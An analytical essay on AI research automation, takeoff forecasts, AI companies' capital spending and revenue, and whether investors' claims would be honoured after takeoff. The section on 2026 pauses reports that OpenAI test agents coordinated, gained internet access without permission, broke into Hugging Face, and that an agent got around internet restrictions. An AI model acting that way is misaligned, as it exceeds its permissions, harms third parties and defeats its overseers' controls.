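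To test judgement more directly, Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Five months earlier, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 51%. Anthropic deliberately selected human mistakes, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. They are more useful for comparing models, although with 129 cases each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points.

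Chan and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic, the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This share of work led by Claude is the figure that comes closest to measuring automation, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a company that sells AI benefits from a high number. If the AI-led work took no time and all the other work were essential and unchanged, research would be about 35% faster. The actual effect could be larger because AI also assists with the other work, or smaller if the AI-led projects were less important.

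Staff surveys are weaker evidence. The fourfold gain comes from 130 Anthropic employees, who estimated how much they would have produced without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and question framing, and noted that people are poor at estimating such effects. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted in May 2026, and engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic calls eightfold "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

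Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced researchers can solve, though the researchers may need hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar pattern in earlier reports from both companies: AI often beats people at making a program faster but does badly at finding the cause of a complicated failure. This unevenness could make progress come in spurts. If two steps each use half of the computing and AI nearly eliminates the computing needed for one, the total falls by about half and then stops falling until AI can improve the other step too.

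### Forecasts

People who forecast AI progress often disagree less than they seem to, because they are predicting different events. In an August 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (the combined effect of more computing and better software) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of past predictions, gave a median of 8%. Both groups answered before most of the evidence from 2026 was available.

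Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a much bolder forecast in May 2026, putting the odds at 60% or better that a model would handle the whole training of its successor before 2029. Clark knows more than most forecasters about research inside an AI laboratory, but his company benefits when investors expect rapid progress. His forecast is compatible with a low chance of tripled growth, because an AI could build its successor no faster than people had.

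Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. METR's figures give about the same date. If the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026 and doubled every four months, it would reach about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, by April 2028. Even then, AI would succeed only half the time on tasks of that length, and METR's tasks are tidier than most research.

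None of these forecasts gives a date for transformative AI. The six-year simulation comes closest, but the six years begin only when AI has taken over all software research. If that happened at the end of 2028, the simulated singularity would come by the end of 2034. Any delay in automating the research would delay the singularity by the same amount, so most of the uncertainty about the date is about when that automation will be complete.

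### The 2026 pauses

Developers may also slow down deliberately. Chan and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately. The agents coordinated, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions, and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

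A two-week pause makes little difference when the doubling time is six months. Once research ran ten times as fast, the same pause would hold back as much progress as a 20-week pause does now. A pause achieves less if it covers only the training of new models, because a laboratory's existing models can keep looking for better algorithms, which it can apply as soon as training resumes. A long pause by a single company is expensive for its shareholders because rivals that keep working may catch up. A pause across the whole industry would instead give all investors more time to earn money from models already on sale.

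### Evidence that would settle the matter

AI labs already have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software is improving, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI. With a few years of this data, outsiders could calculate the strength of the feedback loop instead of guessing it from surveys.

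A laboratory could test whether computing power is a bottleneck by randomly assigning teams to receive extra researchers, extra computing power or both. If extra researchers alone helped almost as much as both together, automated researchers could probably speed up progress on existing chips. If they helped very little, the laboratory would have to keep buying chips. To save money, it could use AI agents instead of extra people, or ask research managers what results they would expect.

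Trammell proposes a similar test of teamwork. Researchers would give progressively larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT, and a fixed amount of time. Beyond some group size, additional agents would mostly repeat each other's work. Researchers could then improve the agents' coordination tools and measure how much that size changed.

The most direct evidence of self-sustaining acceleration would come from a laboratory that kept its staff and chips constant for a year. If its software improved faster in the second half of the year than in the first, and AI had done most of the work, that would show the acceleration on a small scale. A company competing for customers has little reason to try this, but a long shortage of chips or electricity could force it to.

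## Whether the outlays can be recovered before transformative AI

If AI repaid investors before a takeoff, they could lose every remaining claim and still break even. Whether it can do so depends on how much it can earn before it becomes transformative, which Yudkowsky, Christiano and Shulman debated in 2021, before any AI laboratory had large revenues.

### The debate of 2021

Christiano thought competition would bring profits early. He argued that if a company can raise some amount of money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have profitably spent half as much on an AI that would merely transform it. He expected yearly spending on AI research and hardware to reach trillions of dollars before an AI could take over the world, and he thought revenue probably would too.

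Yudkowsky thought the decisive system could come before the profits. He compared AI research to a nuclear reactor, in which the reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last and grows if it is 1.001 times as large. AI research might have a similar threshold, and a laboratory could cross it with a prototype whose predecessors had never earned much.

Regulation could also delay the profits from a useful system. In Yudkowsky's example, regulators would not have approved a self-driving car until a few years after the same technology had ended the world.

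In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (2021), Shulman argued that regulation would not block most of the gains. He pointed to parts of the American economy where companies could already use AI freely, including software (worth close to half a trillion dollars a year), warehouses, factories and much of finance. He expected human-level AI to cause an intelligence explosion in less than a year, but thought a great deal of economic value was "likely to leak out before that". Yudkowsky answered that someone with the same optimism would have predicted a much faster rollout of Covid vaccines. Shulman replied that drugs belong to the most regulated tenth of the economy, and that regulators had still approved the vaccines unusually fast.

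So far the revenue has come largely from programming, as Shulman expected, with Anthropic building its business there, and it has grown faster than Christiano expected. He guessed that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's programming model, might start below $10 million a year and double annually, which would have meant about $320 million by 2026. Anthropic earned about 50 times that in a single quarter. This is good evidence that AI can generate large revenues before it is transformative, but weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, who said his view allowed for such products without requiring them.

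If Christiano's argument is right, investors also have very little time to recover their outlays. Suppose the weaker system costs $50 billion and a better one replaces it six months later. The weaker system must make profits at a rate of $100 billion a year to recover its cost by then.

### What the equipment must earn

Albrecht used the user cost of capital to work out what a single machine must earn. The same formula applies to all of the industry's equipment:

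$$\text{gross profit needed each year}=(r+\delta)\times K$$

Here *r* is the required return, *K* is the equipment's value, and δ is the fraction of that value the equipment loses each year. Gross profit is what customers pay minus running costs such as electricity, before depreciation.

Wachter and Wachter, in the working paper *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), supply the figures for an estimate covering Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. These five companies will have bought about $2.45 trillion of equipment between 2024 and 2027. If it loses 25% of its value a year, about $1.67 trillion will be left at the end. With a required return of 15%, the calculation in trillions of dollars is

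$$(0.15+0.25)\times 1.67\approx 0.67$$

or about $667 billion a year. Of this, $417 billion makes up for the equipment's loss of value and $250 billion is the investors' return.

A required return of 15% is high for companies as large as these, though it lies within the range of 10% to 25% that the fund manager Vanguard publishes. Milder assumptions would be a return of 8% and annual depreciation of 15%. Slower depreciation leaves more equipment in use, so *K* has to change too. For $1.67 trillion to remain out of $2.45 trillion, the average dollar must have been losing value for about 16 months. The following table applies the same average age to other rates.

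| Value lost each year | Equipment left at end of 2027 | Value lost by then | Needed yearly at 8% return | Needed yearly at 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $1.97 trillion | $0.48 trillion | $454 billion | $592 billion |
| 25% | $1.67 trillion | $0.78 trillion | $551 billion | $668 billion |
| 30% | $1.52 trillion | $0.93 trillion | $579 billion | $685 billion |

The mildest assumptions cut the requirement by about a third. A published calculation for the same case gives $480 billion to $500 billion, which implies that slightly more equipment survives.

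At a 15% return, faster depreciation barely raises the yearly requirement, because less equipment remains to earn a return on. Faster depreciation can still cause losses that the formula omits, because it covers only equipment that still has value at the end of 2027. Owners lose money on the rest if they have not earned back its cost by then.

Tasks that current AI could help with and that involve little physical work or legal difficulty account for 59% of American wages, or $8.46 trillion a year. If AI companies and their suppliers kept a third of what customers saved, customers would have to save $2 trillion a year, or 24% of those wages, to provide the required $667 billion.

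A third may be too high. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators captured only about 2.2% of the benefits of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. At that rate, the benefits would have to be worth more than three times the wages in question. That comparison is too pessimistic, because Nordhaus measured profits above a normal return, whereas most of the $667 billion only replaces lost value and pays investors an ordinary return. The five companies also sell to customers outside the United States and use some of the equipment for search and advertising.

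### Revenue at the end of 2026

Revenue is still far below the required $667 billion. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the same quarter, according to press reports cited in *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site. At that rate, the two companies together would take in about $108 billion a year, about a sixth of the requirement.

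OpenAI doesn't publish its accounts, and reports of its revenue conflict. The same article cites the Wall Street Journal for annualized revenue of about $50 billion in late November, almost 20% below the company's own target. Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in September. With either figure, the two laboratories would still be far short of the revenue needed to recover the outlays.

Another measure is the hyperscalers' cloud revenue, which they earn by renting out computing. In the third quarter, Google Cloud's revenue rose by 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, and Amazon's cloud revenue rose by 39% to $46 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Together, the increases come to about $114 billion at an annual rate. Some of this growth had nothing to do with AI, and some came from the laboratories' spending, so the total can't be added to the laboratories'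 own revenue.

These comparisons are slightly unfair to the companies, because the $667 billion applies only after they have bought everything planned for 2027, so they have about a year to close the gap.

### The third-quarter results

The companies are spending more than they can pay for from their own income. Business Standard reports that Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft spent $207 billion on AI-related capital expenditure in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier. They planned to spend another $232 billion in the fourth quarter, which would bring the year's total close to $750 billion.

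Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capex. It was negative at all four companies except Microsoft. Alphabet's fell from $24.5 billion a year earlier to minus $9.1 billion, its second negative quarter since it went public in 2004. All four companies still reported profits, which are calculated by subtracting depreciation instead of capex.

The four companies lost $900 billion in market value on the Thursday after the results. Investors were reacting to more than capex. Alphabet, which accounted for $500 billion of the loss, had also reported slower growth in its search business, where users were reading AI summaries instead of following links. Amazon fell by 7% and Meta by 6%. CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, smaller companies that rent out AI computing, had already fallen by more than 30% each in October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite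 $80.7B Net Loss* (2026), as investors worried about debt and the cost of expansion.

Alphabet has borrowed money and plans to sell $85 billion of new shares, and Meta plans to sell up to $95 billion. A company that pays for data centres from advertising profits can wait many years to recover the money, but one that depends on lenders and new shareholders may have to stop building when they lose patience, even if its equipment would eventually have earned back its cost.

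### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published detailed accounts before it listed its shares in November 2026, so outsiders can check its progress in recovering its outlays more closely than OpenAI's. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) put its 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion, 12 times the previous year's. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) put its revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third, so quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%.

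Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, according to results it added to its prospectus on 2 November (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It lost $1.26 billion in the first nine months, including $693 million in the first half, leaving roughly $570 million for the third quarter. The 11% margin that Zvi reported for that quarter was an adjusted figure, which leaves out some costs.

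IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026) gives a net loss of about $104 billion for the nine months, but $94.3 billion of this was a non-cash charge on convertible notes and similar instruments. The company's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash. Some of the cash inflow in the first half depended on when customers paid and when suppliers were paid.

Anthropic has spent very little of what investors gave it. Zvi calculates that before the share sale it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The sale and the private placement alongside it raised roughly another $105 billion, leaving it with about $237 billion before fees and later spending.

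That money has to cover much larger obligations. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic has committed to pay $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, of which $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. An earlier Korea Times report that the company would spend $518 billion in the coming year does not fit this schedule.

The first year's payments look manageable because Anthropic has more than three times the cash it needs, and a year of revenue at the third-quarter pace would almost cover them too. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $117 billion a year. If computing costs stay at about 60% of revenue, Anthropic will need around $195 billion in revenue a year, nearly three times its third-quarter pace.

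Most of the contracts would be hard to get out of. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic must pay minimum amounts to Google and Amazon whether or not it uses the computing, and it can leave its equipment leases from Broadcom only if one side defaults. The main exception is a deal with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion, about an eighth of the total, which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

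Anthropic's customers have made no such promises. Usage-based sales made up about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Two customers accounted for about a fifth of revenue. If they moved to a cheaper model, Anthropic would lose that income immediately but still have to pay its bills.

The accounts also show that existing models bring in far more than they cost to run. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on computing for customers. After partner fees and marketing were also deducted, it kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue. It spent at least $5.9 billion more on computing for training, research and internal use. Anthropic could therefore make large profits by stopping research, but only until rivals matched its models.

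As Zvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic is betting that it can stay ahead by automating AI research. This makes the investment hard to classify, because payments that run into the 2030s make sense if ordinary business continues for a decade, but automating the research could start a takeoff that ends ordinary business. Shareholders need AI research to advance fast enough to keep Anthropic ahead, but not so fast that the takeoff comes before the profits.

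A recent delay suggests that investors do not always want maximum speed. On 30 November, Anthropic postponed training of its next model by at least six weeks to meet safety goals, and its shares rose 15.9% that day. Nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the delay, because the shares joined major stock indexes the same day and traders were speculating about strong November sales. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor. That wait would give models already on sale more time to earn money.

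Anthropic's share price has moved too much to show whether the outlays can be recovered. It started at $83, opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading, fell below $83 within a week and closed at $126 on 4 December, which valued the company at about $1.66 trillion. Without growth, a 10% return at that price requires annual profits of $166 billion, more than twice the company's annualized third-quarter revenue. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*, expects shareholders to watch whether the company can stop depending on constant new money from investors and suppliers. The Korea Times reported that Amodei told CNBC he would like to borrow at some point.

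### Takeoff in two, five or ten years

Suppose an investor buys chips for 100 that lose 25% of their value each year and earn exactly their user cost, which is that loss plus a required return of 15%. The chips bring in 40 in the first year, 30 in the second and 22.5 in the third, and repay the 100 after about three years and five months. The table compares how much cash the owners of these chips and of other claims that cost 100 have received if takeoff comes after two, five or ten years.

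| Claim bought for 100 | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that earn their full user cost | 70 | 122 | 151 |
| Chips that earn half of it | 35 | 61 | 75 |
| Ten-year bond paying 6% | 12 | 30 | 160 |
| Share that pays no dividend | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If takeoff comes in two years, none of these investors will have recovered her money. The bondholder is in a much worse position than the owner of the chips because she gets most of her money back only when the bond matures, although people usually consider bonds safer. The shareholder can sell her share before takeoff, but the buyer faces the same problem. Anthropic plans to pay no dividends, according to Zvi.

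Chips that earn their full user cost pay for themselves well within five years, but those that earn only half of it wear out before recovering their purchase price, even if takeoff never happens. If takeoff is at least five years away, ordinary competition is therefore a greater danger to a chip owner than the takeoff itself. Over ten years, owners also have to replace most of their equipment at least once, and each replacement has to pay for itself.

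To earn her 15% return rather than only break even in cash, the investor needs a claim with an expected value at takeoff of 56 if takeoff comes after two years, 24 if it comes after five and 6 if it comes after ten. These amounts equal what the chips would still have been worth. If the claim would be worth 400 when others honour it, the probability that they do must be at least 14%, 6% or 1.4% respectively.

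A company that keeps expanding is in a worse position than the owner of a single batch of chips. The four hyperscalers' spending grew by 83% in a year. If a company's purchases had always grown at that rate, it would have made about 45% of its total outlay in the previous 12 months. Much of that total would then be unrecovered whenever takeoff came, even if every chip paid for itself on schedule.

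The suppliers share this risk. If Anthropic's payments after September 2027 are spread evenly, only about a quarter of its commitments will have come due by the end of 2028. A takeoff at that point could leave Broadcom, Google and Amazon with equipment built for a customer whose contracts now had little value.

### Why companies invest anyway

A company that may lose its money on an uncertain technology would normally wait to learn more. Economists call the opportunity to invest later a real option, and it usually becomes more valuable as uncertainty grows. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race to AGI in which waiting is nearly worthless because the winner takes everything. In the model, deployment may also cause a catastrophe that hurts the winner and loser equally.

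A simplified example shows why this risk does not slow the race. Deploying the AI costs a company 20, and the winner's prize is worth 100. Whoever deploys it, there is a 20% chance that it fails and costs each of two companies an amount *D*. The company that deploys first can expect

$$0.8\times100-20-0.2D=60-0.2D$$

while a company that lets its rival go first can expect −0.2*D*. Going first is better by 60, however large *D* is. If *D* is 500, a company that deploys expects to lose 40, but it expects to lose 100 if it waits and its rival deploys. Both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the conditions under which companies go ahead despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

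Tan suggests making developers liable for the damage or having the winner share the prize. In the example, neither company would gain by going first if the loser received at least 37.5% of the prize.

The model depends on second place being worth almost nothing, which has not been true so far. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue during 2026, but OpenAI's revenue still grew by about 49% in the third quarter. Tan cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who used different assumptions and found instead that restraint can be stable before a race begins if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

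Tan's result also applies only to losses that everyone shares. If Meta buys too many chips, the loss falls on Meta's shareholders, not Google's. The model can therefore explain why the fear of catastrophe doesn't stop a race, but it is less useful for explaining why the fear of wasting money doesn't.

Part of that second explanation is that ordering too little computing can cost more than ordering too much. Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, as Tom's Hardware reports, so it has to guess future demand. If a shortage costs *u* in lost profit for each missing unit and an idle unit costs *o*, a company maximises its expected profit by ordering a quantity *Q* such that

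$$P(\text{demand}\le Q)=\frac{u}{u+o}$$

In the first half of 2026, each dollar that Anthropic spent on computing for customers brought in about $4.50 after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. With *u* at 4.5 and *o* at 1, the company should order enough to meet demand in 82% of possible outcomes. A sensible order would therefore usually leave it with spare computing.

The right order size depends heavily on the profit margin. If competition cut the profit on a dollar of computing to 50 cents, Anthropic should order only enough to meet demand in the lowest third of outcomes. It could also cover a shortage by renting computing at short notice for a higher price. If that price were always double, each dollar of computing it was short would cost only one extra dollar, and the right order would meet demand in half of the outcomes. The extra cost can be large. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch*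 reports a $5 billion charge in the third quarter for computing hardware that Anthropic bought at a premium because of high demand.

Idle chips keep some value for a laboratory because it can use them for research. But the formula averages over good and bad outcomes, and a company that goes bankrupt in a bad outcome cannot benefit from the good ones. Microsoft could survive ordering far too much, but Anthropic has fixed bills and customers who can leave, so it should order less than the formula suggests.

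### Whether only AGI could justify the spending

In 2025, David Cahn argued in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments companies were proposing for the next decade. The companies were then discussing data centres that would draw 100 or even 250 gigawatts. ChatGPT was earning a little over $12 billion a year and Anthropic a little over $5 billion.

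Cahn thought companies were building as if AGI was becoming more likely, even though leading researchers were pushing back their forecasts and the newest models seemed to bring smaller improvements. He added that the boom might even delay AGI, because laboratories were hiring researchers away from universities and putting nearly all their resources into one approach. He also rejected stockpiling chips for later use, because they lose value too quickly.

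Revenue has since grown much faster than this argument suggested. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $5 billion to $68 billion, and OpenAI's from about $12 billion to perhaps $50 billion. The table shows when their combined revenue would reach $667 billion a year at different growth rates. The last column assumes that hyperscalers receive 60% of that revenue, so the two laboratories would need $1.1 trillion a year.

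| Growth per quarter | $667 billion a year | $1.1 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 48%, about the third-quarter rate | late 2027 | early 2028 |
| 24% | late 2028 | spring 2029 |
| 10% | summer 2031 | late 2032 |

If revenue kept growing at the third-quarter rate, it would arrive roughly in time to pay for the equipment. If it grew 10% a quarter, equipment bought by the end of 2027 would have lost about two thirds of its remaining value before revenue reached even the lower figure. The calculation leaves out the hyperscalers' other AI customers, but it also counts everything the hyperscalers receive as gross profit, ignoring their electricity and staff costs.

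A reader of Cahn's essay argued instead that useful AI agents could repay the investment without being AGI. If they made the world economy 3% more productive and cut global wage costs by 1%, the gain would be about $3.9 trillion a year. Sellers who kept a third of that would earn about $1.3 trillion, easily enough to pay for the equipment bought through 2027. At 2.2%, they would earn only about $85 billion.

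Cahn's claim is therefore too strong for the spending companies have committed to. Saving 24% of the wages for suitable tasks would be an enormous change, but it wouldn't require AI that could do everything people do. The claim is more convincing for data centres drawing hundreds of gigawatts, because revenue can't keep growing at its present rate for many more years unless AI takes over a large part of the economy's work.

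### What the next accounts could show

Hyperscalers could answer much of the question by reporting what each year's equipment has earned. If the chips Microsoft bought in 2024 had earned back their cost by the end of 2027, investors would know that payback within four years was possible. Company-wide cloud revenue can't show this because it combines revenue from old and new chips, and from AI and ordinary computing.

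Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, partly because demand grew faster than the capacity the company had ordered. Much more capacity is due in 2027, and Anthropic warns that costs may come before the matching revenue. If revenue per dollar stays near $2 as that capacity arrives, customers want the extra computing at close to current prices, but if it falls below $1, the company will again depend on investors to pay its bills.

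The SpaceXAI contract provides an earlier test, because Anthropic can give notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. If it leaves without replacing the capacity, it probably ordered more than it needed. If it keeps paying the full price of about $3.1 billion a month, it presumably expects to use the chips.

None of these accounts can rule out Yudkowsky's case, in which revenue looks healthy until a laboratory crosses a threshold. Shulman said he would have moved towards that view if a single discovery had caused a sudden large jump in AI's programming or mathematical performance without a matching increase in computing. After such a jump, investors would have reason to count only the cash they expected to receive very soon.

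## Whether company insiders and governments would honour investors' claims

An investor who hasn't earned back her investment by the time of takeoff depends on whoever controls the AI afterwards to pay her. Even if the AI obeys its owners rather than seizing everything for itself, a few executives or a government could decide not to pay her, and many of the ways they might avoid paying would be legal.

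### Voting rights at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale in November, describes five classes of shares, some with votes but no right to profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% | No |
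| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that Anthropic's founders decide by majority how to use their single Class F share. If they can't agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Anthropic warns Class A holders that they generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any vote.

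The founders' control ends once fewer than three of them have been left in their holding company for 90 days. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a 450-day transition then begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F share for nothing. Public shareholders would still have little power. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would from then on serve staggered three-year terms, and that the trust would still choose most of them.

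The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026). Its trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They can't dismiss the chief executive, but the directors they elect could. Zvi reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

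### What Anthropic's shareholders can enforce

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter to illustrate how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Musk offered so much more than Twitter seemed to be worth that, in Gadinis's view, its directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they thought he would run it badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh the harm to the public and refuse.

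Shareholders can sue if directors fail to do this balancing. In a listed Delaware company such as Anthropic, shareholders who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,000 shares. But directors meet their duty if they are well informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and decide in a way that some person of sound judgment would approve. A board that spent most of the company's profits after takeoff on curing diseases could probably pass this test.

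Shareholders also can't normally demand a dividend. Anthropic doesn't expect to pay one "in the foreseeable future" (quoted in Kahawatungu, *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, 2026). If it ever does, it must pay the same amount on every Class A and Class N share, so the founders can't pay themselves a dividend without also paying public shareholders.

Anthropic's founders own about a tenth of the company. If it paid a $10 billion dividend, they would receive about $1 billion, but if it spent the money on a project they favour, they would influence the use of all $10 billion. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their equity, which would cut the founders' share of the dividend to about $200 million and leave their votes unchanged. The charities that received the shares would want dividends but could not outvote the founders.

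Anthropic has already made one large gift of this kind. It put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at $83 each. Buyers in the public sale knew about the fund and could allow for it in the price they paid, but they would bear part of the cost of any later gift.

The law can also put other people's claims ahead of shareholders'. Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. If a court awarded the victims more than the company owned, shareholders would receive nothing, even if everyone had obeyed the law.

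Insiders with firm control have nevertheless often treated other shareholders well. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who compared the shares of technology companies that went public from 1980 onwards with similar stocks. Three years after listing, companies with more than one class of shares were about 19 percentage points ahead, and companies with a single class were 2.4 points behind. Founders may keep special voting rights mostly when their companies are unusually promising, so the rights may not have caused the difference. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, which began paying dividends in 2024. But companies like Meta still need investors' goodwill, because they pay staff in shares and sometimes sell more of them. A laboratory whose AI did its research and earned all the money it needed would have neither of these reasons to please investors.

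Amazon and Google may be better placed than public investors to get paid, although their Class N shares carry no votes. Each had a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and Anthropic runs its models in their data centres. They could press for payment by refusing to renew their computing contracts with Anthropic, at least until it had enough capacity of its own.

### How OpenAI changed its terms

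OpenAI began as a charity, and when it first took outside investment in 2019, it capped investors' returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and anything above that went to the charity. An investor whose $10 million stake grew to $5 billion would have received $1 billion.

OpenAI also told investors to think of their investment as something like a donation, because it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". It said its duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit. Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology covered only systems built before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. Microsoft had therefore paid billions of dollars for a licence that could exclude the most valuable systems.

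The restructuring of October 2025 removed these limits. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on profits. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% and kept the right to appoint directors, while Microsoft held about 27%. Microsoft's rights to the technology were extended to 2032 and included models built after AGI. A panel of experts would have to verify any claim that AGI had been achieved. However, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security. Anthropic's directors must balance the company's purpose against shareholders' interests.

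Investors therefore gained a stronger claim when OpenAI needed far more money than a charity could raise. This shows that insiders will honour and even improve investors' terms when they depend on their money. It also shows that a laboratory's founding promises can change in about six years, and a laboratory that no longer needed money could bargain for terms that are worse for investors.

### Why a state might break its promise

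Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. The economist Raymond Vernon called it the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A country that wants a mine offers a foreign company low taxes, because the company can still go elsewhere. A mine, like a data centre, is hard to move, so once the company has dug it, the government can raise taxes or seize it. In 1971, Chile nationalised its largest copper mines and deducted past "excess" profits from the compensation, which left nothing for the main American owners.

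A ruler who can break promises also suffers, because lenders charge more or refuse to lend. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that England solved this problem by limiting its kings. Charles II had stopped repaying his bankers in 1672. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and borrowing, and many of the state's lenders had influence in Parliament. Government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years, and the interest rate fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% by the 1730s. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh later found that borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the revolution. Investors therefore seem to have trusted the new institutions only after long experience, which a fast takeoff would leave no time for.

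Even a state that cares only about revenue may honour claims because it would lose future taxes by breaking them. If seizure yields assets worth *A* but costs the state a tax flow of *f* a year forever, and the state discounts the future at a rate *r*, it gains by seizing them only when

$$A>\frac{f}{r}$$

In an invented example with a discount rate of 4%, a state could seize assets worth 100 but would lose 5 a year in taxes from investors who no longer trusted it. The lost taxes have a present value of 125, so the state honours the investors' claims. After a takeoff, the assets are worth 1,000 and the state would lose 20 a year in taxes. Those losses have a present value of only 500, so the state gains by seizing the assets. The last three rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

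| Case | Value to the state of seized assets | Value of lost taxes | State's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before takeoff | 100 | 125 | Honour |
| After takeoff | 1,000 | 500 | Seize |
| After takeoff, if the state can use the assets only 40% as well | 400 | 500 | Honour |
| After takeoff, if the lost taxes would have grown by 3% a year | 1,000 | 2,000 | Honour |
| After takeoff, at a discount rate of 10% | 1,000 | 200 | Seize |

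In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011), Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin found that governments were more likely to nationalise oil companies when prices were high and when courts and other institutions were weak. This supports the idea that more valuable assets tempt governments to seize them. A high *V* in the formula for the investor's expected return would therefore reduce *p* even if no AI disobeyed people.

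### Whether states would still need private investors

The example assumes that takeoff multiplies the assets by ten and the flow at risk by only four. That would happen if private investors had become less important to further growth. Restraint would be worthwhile for the state only if the flow at risk exceeded 40 a year.

At present, states badly need investors. AI chips lose value quickly, so a government that seized every data centre would soon have to pay for new equipment. It would also lose the taxes on everything investors would otherwise have built. Alphabet and Meta are selling shares to pay for construction, and a seizure in one country would probably make such sales harder everywhere.

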